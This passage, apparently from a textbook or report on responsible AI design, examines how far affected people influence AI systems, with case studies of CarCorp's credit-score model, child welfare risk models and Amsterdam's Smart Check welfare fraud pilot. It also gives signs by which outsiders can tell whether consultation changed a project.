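CarCorp could not legally obtain exact credit scores without people's consent, and had approximate scores for only about 10% of its leads. Staff believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of getting a loan, so they used 500 as the cutoff. But many scores came as ranges such as 476–525, which include values on both sides of the cutoff. Free tax data did not help, and the team would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it was useful. Two months later, the company halted the project.

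The choice of target could have mattered a lot to borrowers. If a man had a credit score of 480 and one dealer in his city often lent to people like him, a model that predicts dealers' decisions might send his details to that dealer, while a model that identifies people with scores above 500 would discard them. But a model of dealers' decisions would also learn any prejudice in those decisions, and the credit-score model might send dealers customers they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either target is obviously fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended mostly on the available data and the wish to keep dealers.

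The paper describes no interviews with borrowers. A business analyst at CarCorp complained that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that the company could not record, such as a divorce or unstable income. Borrowers could have explained which of these problems were over. Suppose a woman had told the team that her credit collapsed during a divorce but she had since held a steady job for two years. Her story would be a reason to predict whether she can repay a loan now, but it would be of little use to a team that had already decided to predict her credit score. To act on it, CarCorp would have needed more data from dealers. The data scientists had asked the business side to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, but dealers had little incentive to share them.

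### What companies and researchers let people influence

CarCorp is only one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several of its parent company's other projects. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who develop AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most respondents (58%) had involved typical users of their system, but far fewer had involved other people it affected.

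| Group | Respondents whose system affected it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected without using the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At least six in seven respondents whose systems affected the public did not involve the public, even assuming that everyone who did involve the public had such a system.

Companies mostly asked for outside opinions once they had something to show, through prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%). None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said managers or a client had set it, and only three had used outside opinions to check whether the objective was worth pursuing.

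Eight of the ten said findings could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said findings could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that managers cared only about bad publicity.

Stakeholder involvement may be less common than reported, because the recruitment material mentioned it and probably attracted people who cared about it. But developers may also not know about interviews that colleagues held before the project reached them.

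*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on a review of 80 papers that described participatory AI projects and on interviews with 12 of the researchers involved.

| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
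| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

The zero arose partly because the reviewers included only papers about designing an AI system. A project whose participants had persuaded the team not to use AI would probably not have qualified. The other figures are harder to dismiss, since these projects advertised their participatory methods.

Most of the contact was also brief. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One researcher admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours of contact, but thought this was better than nothing. Others blamed the brevity on company targets, short grants and pressure to publish quickly.

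Several projects relied on user-experience specialists to talk to participants and report back to the people building the model. One interviewee from such a project had hardly spoken to the participants. A developer who hears only a summary cannot ask follow-up questions. In the clinic, the developer could sit in on a few interviews, if the patients agree, and ask one or two questions at the end.

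### Fixed data, fixed models and fixed purposes

Sometimes the team wants to act on a finding but cannot. Zytko, Wisniewski and colleagues (2022) point out in their conference panel, *Participatory Design of AI Systems*, that the training data, the model or the decisions it will make may be fixed before anyone takes part. Fixing each one rules out different changes.

| What is fixed | A finding the clinic cannot build into its model | What it can still do |
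|---|---|---|
| Data | Patients miss appointments that start before the first bus, but the old records contain no addresses | Ask about travel at booking and use the answers in a later version |
| Model | Patients who cancel object to being in the same class as those who attend, but a supplier defined the target | Adjust the threshold, complain to the supplier or buy another product |
| Purpose | Patients want somebody to answer the phone, but the grant pays only for software that fills empty slots | Take the finding to whoever awards the grant |

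Some limits are much harder to change than others. CarCorp could not ignore the law on credit scores, but it might have paid dealers to share their decisions. When a developer says that a limit is fixed, it is worth asking who set it and what it would take to change it.

These limits are also a reason not to exaggerate users' role when describing the interviews. Zytko and colleagues complain that AI researchers use the term "participatory design" for almost any light contact with users, even a single workshop. The term properly means that people work alongside the designers and share in decisions over a long period. A one-hour interview is not participatory design, but it can still be worthwhile. In five minutes, a patient can correct a record that wrongly lists her as a no-show, but researchers should not then claim that she helped to design the model.

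### Parents who reject the risk score

Child welfare agencies in several American states use predictive risk models to help decide which families to investigate for abuse or neglect. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues asked people with experience of the child welfare system whether agencies should use such models at all. They held seven online design workshops, rather than interviews, with 35 participants. Most were parents affected by the system or people who worked in it, and some were both.

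Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. Many thought that agencies punished families who needed support, and that a risk score would make this worse. One mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, but the agency investigated her and removed her child. She feared that parents would now have to fight a computer system as well as the agency.

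Participants also disputed what the data meant. A model might treat six earlier cases as a sign that a parent is dangerous. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had been in foster care herself, thought six cases meant the system had failed to help the family six times. She would have used the same records to evaluate the agency.

Other participants suggested a tool that tells teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when a report is unnecessary. Some wanted the government to give money directly to families instead of spending it on models, and some wanted to abolish the child welfare system. Several would have accepted a model used to decide which families got help first, although others worried that this would put more families under surveillance. A few thought that risk scores might reduce individual workers' bias until larger reforms arrived.

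Participants in these workshops wanted models to exclude postcodes and demographic data, and to include information about the caseworker and the services a family had received. A developer could list these requests as requirements and carry on with the project. Each item would be accurate, but the list would leave out what most participants had come to say.

The workshops cannot show how common this view is. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents, included few people who had been in foster care, and excluded children. Someone an agency failed to protect as a child might well want more investigations. Parents' rejection of a model is therefore not automatically a reason to abandon it, but the agency should respond to their objections before working on the inputs.

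Some participants distrusted the researchers too. One suspected that the inventors of the models were running the study to prepare answers to their critics. Stapleton and colleagues were independent of any agency, but they thought the suspicion reasonable because most earlier research had helped agencies build these tools. They also mention that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it without needing anyone on the project to give them a veto.

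### Amsterdam consults its welfare recipients

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to decide which applications for benefits an investigator should examine. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

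In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a standing 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others representing recipients' interests. This was a consultation, not an interview study. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of variables and excluded some that might introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

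The city continued, and officials had serious reasons. More than half of the existing investigations of applications found nothing wrong, so caseworkers were already putting many honest people through an unpleasant process in which investigators can demand bank records and even visit homes unannounced. The city expected a good model to refer fewer people for investigation and find more of the applications with errors. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which describes the pilot to the public, the city argued that the model would treat groups more equally than caseworkers did, work better and lead to fewer unnecessary checks. It called this last advantage "proportionality", so both sides appealed to the same principle. The project manager thought the council would never have supported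 the model, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system.

The city tested the first version on past applications, without consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this share as 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. A different measure would have suggested the opposite bias, because among the people the model flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the Dutch ones. The city preferred its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

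The team changed how much each past case counted in training, which reduced the bias on the old applications. In 2023 the city ran a pilot with real consequences on nearly 1,600 new applications.

| | First model, past applications | Reweighted model, past applications | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Almost no difference | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
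| Sex | Men wrongly flagged more often | Little change | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often |

The model also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, the correction used for the Uli posts would turn a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, into a real chance of only about 9%. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

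In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs announced that he was stopping the pilot. A few months later, he said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Stopping the model did not end unfair investigations, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

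The consultation influenced the inputs but not the decision to go ahead. One council member said the risk of discrimination was one reason for the council's opposition, and the pilot supported that concern. But the council had also objected on grounds of rights and proportionality. A more accurate model would not have answered those objections, and a better complaints procedure might not have either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

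### When participation mainly serves the institution

Critics have argued that participation can be extractive, when an institution takes people's time and knowledge for goals they do not share, or cosmetic, when the institution has already decided and wants to appear to have listened. Delgado and colleagues cite Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels data for a company, for example, participates only as a worker. Delgado and colleagues conclude that some participation may be worse than none, because it can harm participants or replace something more meaningful.

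The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and thanks the Participation Council for "valuable input". It mentions that the project ended, but not that the council had asked the city 20 months earlier to end it. A reader would probably assume that the council had supported the pilot.

Paying participants only partly addresses the objection about extraction. A parent who describes losing her child may accept a gift card and still feel used if the interview helps an agency investigate more families like hers. The team could also offer something that serves her purposes. In the child welfare workshops, for example, participants wanted researchers to use data to help parents challenge false claims by agencies.

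The best protection against cosmetic participation is to write down who can decide what before the first interview. Delgado and colleagues describe a range from consulting people, through including them in discussions and collaborating on designs, to letting them own the process. They do not think that every project should aim for ownership. A clinic might agree on these rights:

| Decision | What patients can do |
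|---|---|
| Whether to predict missed appointments at all | Refuse, unless the clinic's governing board overrules them in public |
| Whether to use an input that patients consider private | Veto it |
| How bad a long wait is compared with an empty slot | Decide jointly with the staff |
| Which training algorithm to use | Ask for an explanation |

Twenty people interviewed separately cannot exercise these rights, because they never meet. The clinic would need a panel of patients that continues to meet and can read the interview findings. The panel should not depend entirely on the clinic's goodwill. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the pilot ended. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam* (2024) gives a general reason, that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly, and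 does not mention Smart Check. Whatever the reason, the Participation Council could no longer ask what had happened to its advice.

An option to stop a project only matters if people can use it before the institution has spent most of the money. It also needs an agreed procedure, because giving one group a veto can hurt others. For example, parents should not be the only people who decide how an agency protects children, and taxpayers have an interest in whether benefits go to those entitled to them. In Amsterdam, the elected city council could have voted on the pilot once the Participation Council objected. Instead, officials told city council members about it in the month it was due to start, and one member complained that they were being informed rather than asked.

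Kallina and colleagues propose legally requiring companies to report, before development begins, how they agreed on the system's objective with the people affected. Their survey gives some reason to think this could work. Only 28% of respondents said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this among their most important reasons. A company could still treat the report as a formality, so someone outside the company would have to check it.

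Institutions should also publish a response to each main finding, including those they reject. Amsterdam's guidelines now tell officials to explain their choices honestly and clearly. A response to the Participation Council might have read:

> You asked us to stop because only 3% of applications are fraudulent. We will continue, because more than half of our current investigations find nothing wrong. If the pilot does not reduce the number of people we investigate, we will end it.

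The council might still have disagreed, but it would have had a promise to which it could hold the city.

### Consulting people about a model used everywhere

Decision rights are fairly easy to define when a clinic has 10,000 patients, but it is much less clear whom to consult about a general-purpose language model, because other organisations may use it for purposes its developer never considered. Delgado and colleagues question whether meaningful participation is possible at this scale. Millions of people nominally contribute because developers train on their writing, but this gives them no say in what the model is for. Kallina and colleagues list the problem as an open research question, along with how to involve people affected by a product when its supplier has no contact with them.

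More interviews do not solve this. Even Anthropic's very large interview study reached only people with Claude accounts, but language models can also affect people who have never used them. For example, if a welfare office uses a language model to summarise applications, the company that built the model may not know that a particular applicant exists, and she may not know which company built it.

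The office does know, so it can adapt the system locally. Applicants and caseworkers could help decide which documents the model is given, what a summary must include and whether it may comment on an applicant's honesty. They could also test the system on invented applications and decide that caseworkers should keep reading the original documents. The feminicide alerts worked similarly. All the groups shared one news platform, but some needed their own classifier.

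Local adaptation has limits. If the model often misunderstands applications in Tigrinya, the office can stop using it for them, but only the supplier can improve the model. The office's contract could require the supplier to respond to documented failures within a set time. A single office may be too small a customer to insist on this, but 50 offices that record failures in the same way might be able to. None of this lets applicants decide whether a company should build such a model, which is a matter for legislators.

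### Signs that the interviews had no effect

An outsider can often tell whether interviews changed anything by comparing documents from before and after them. Signs that nothing changed can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The interviews began after a contract had fixed the purpose | The team had spoken to people before signing it |
| The target, data and error costs are the same before and after | The interviews confirmed the original plan |
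| Only the wording and the screens changed | People complained only about those |
| The final report counts the participants but names no decision they influenced | The report is a short summary |
| Every finding supports the project | Few people objected |
| Participants never heard what happened | The team lost touch with them |

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one. If the team says the interviews confirmed its plan, the outsider can ask what interview answer would have changed the plan. A team that took the interviews seriously should be able to describe such an answer.

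A change made after the interviews may have had nothing to do with them. An outsider should ask the team for a decision that would have been different without the interviews, and for the transcript passage that led to it. A team that recorded the evidence behind each decision can find both in a few minutes. The outsider should also check when the decision was made, because a developer may have removed a variable in March for lack of data and later credited the decision to interviews held in May.

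It also helps to ask a few participants what they most wanted to change, and then to look for those requests in the published responses. If they remember asking the city to stop but the report lists a request for fewer variables, the report omits the main finding.
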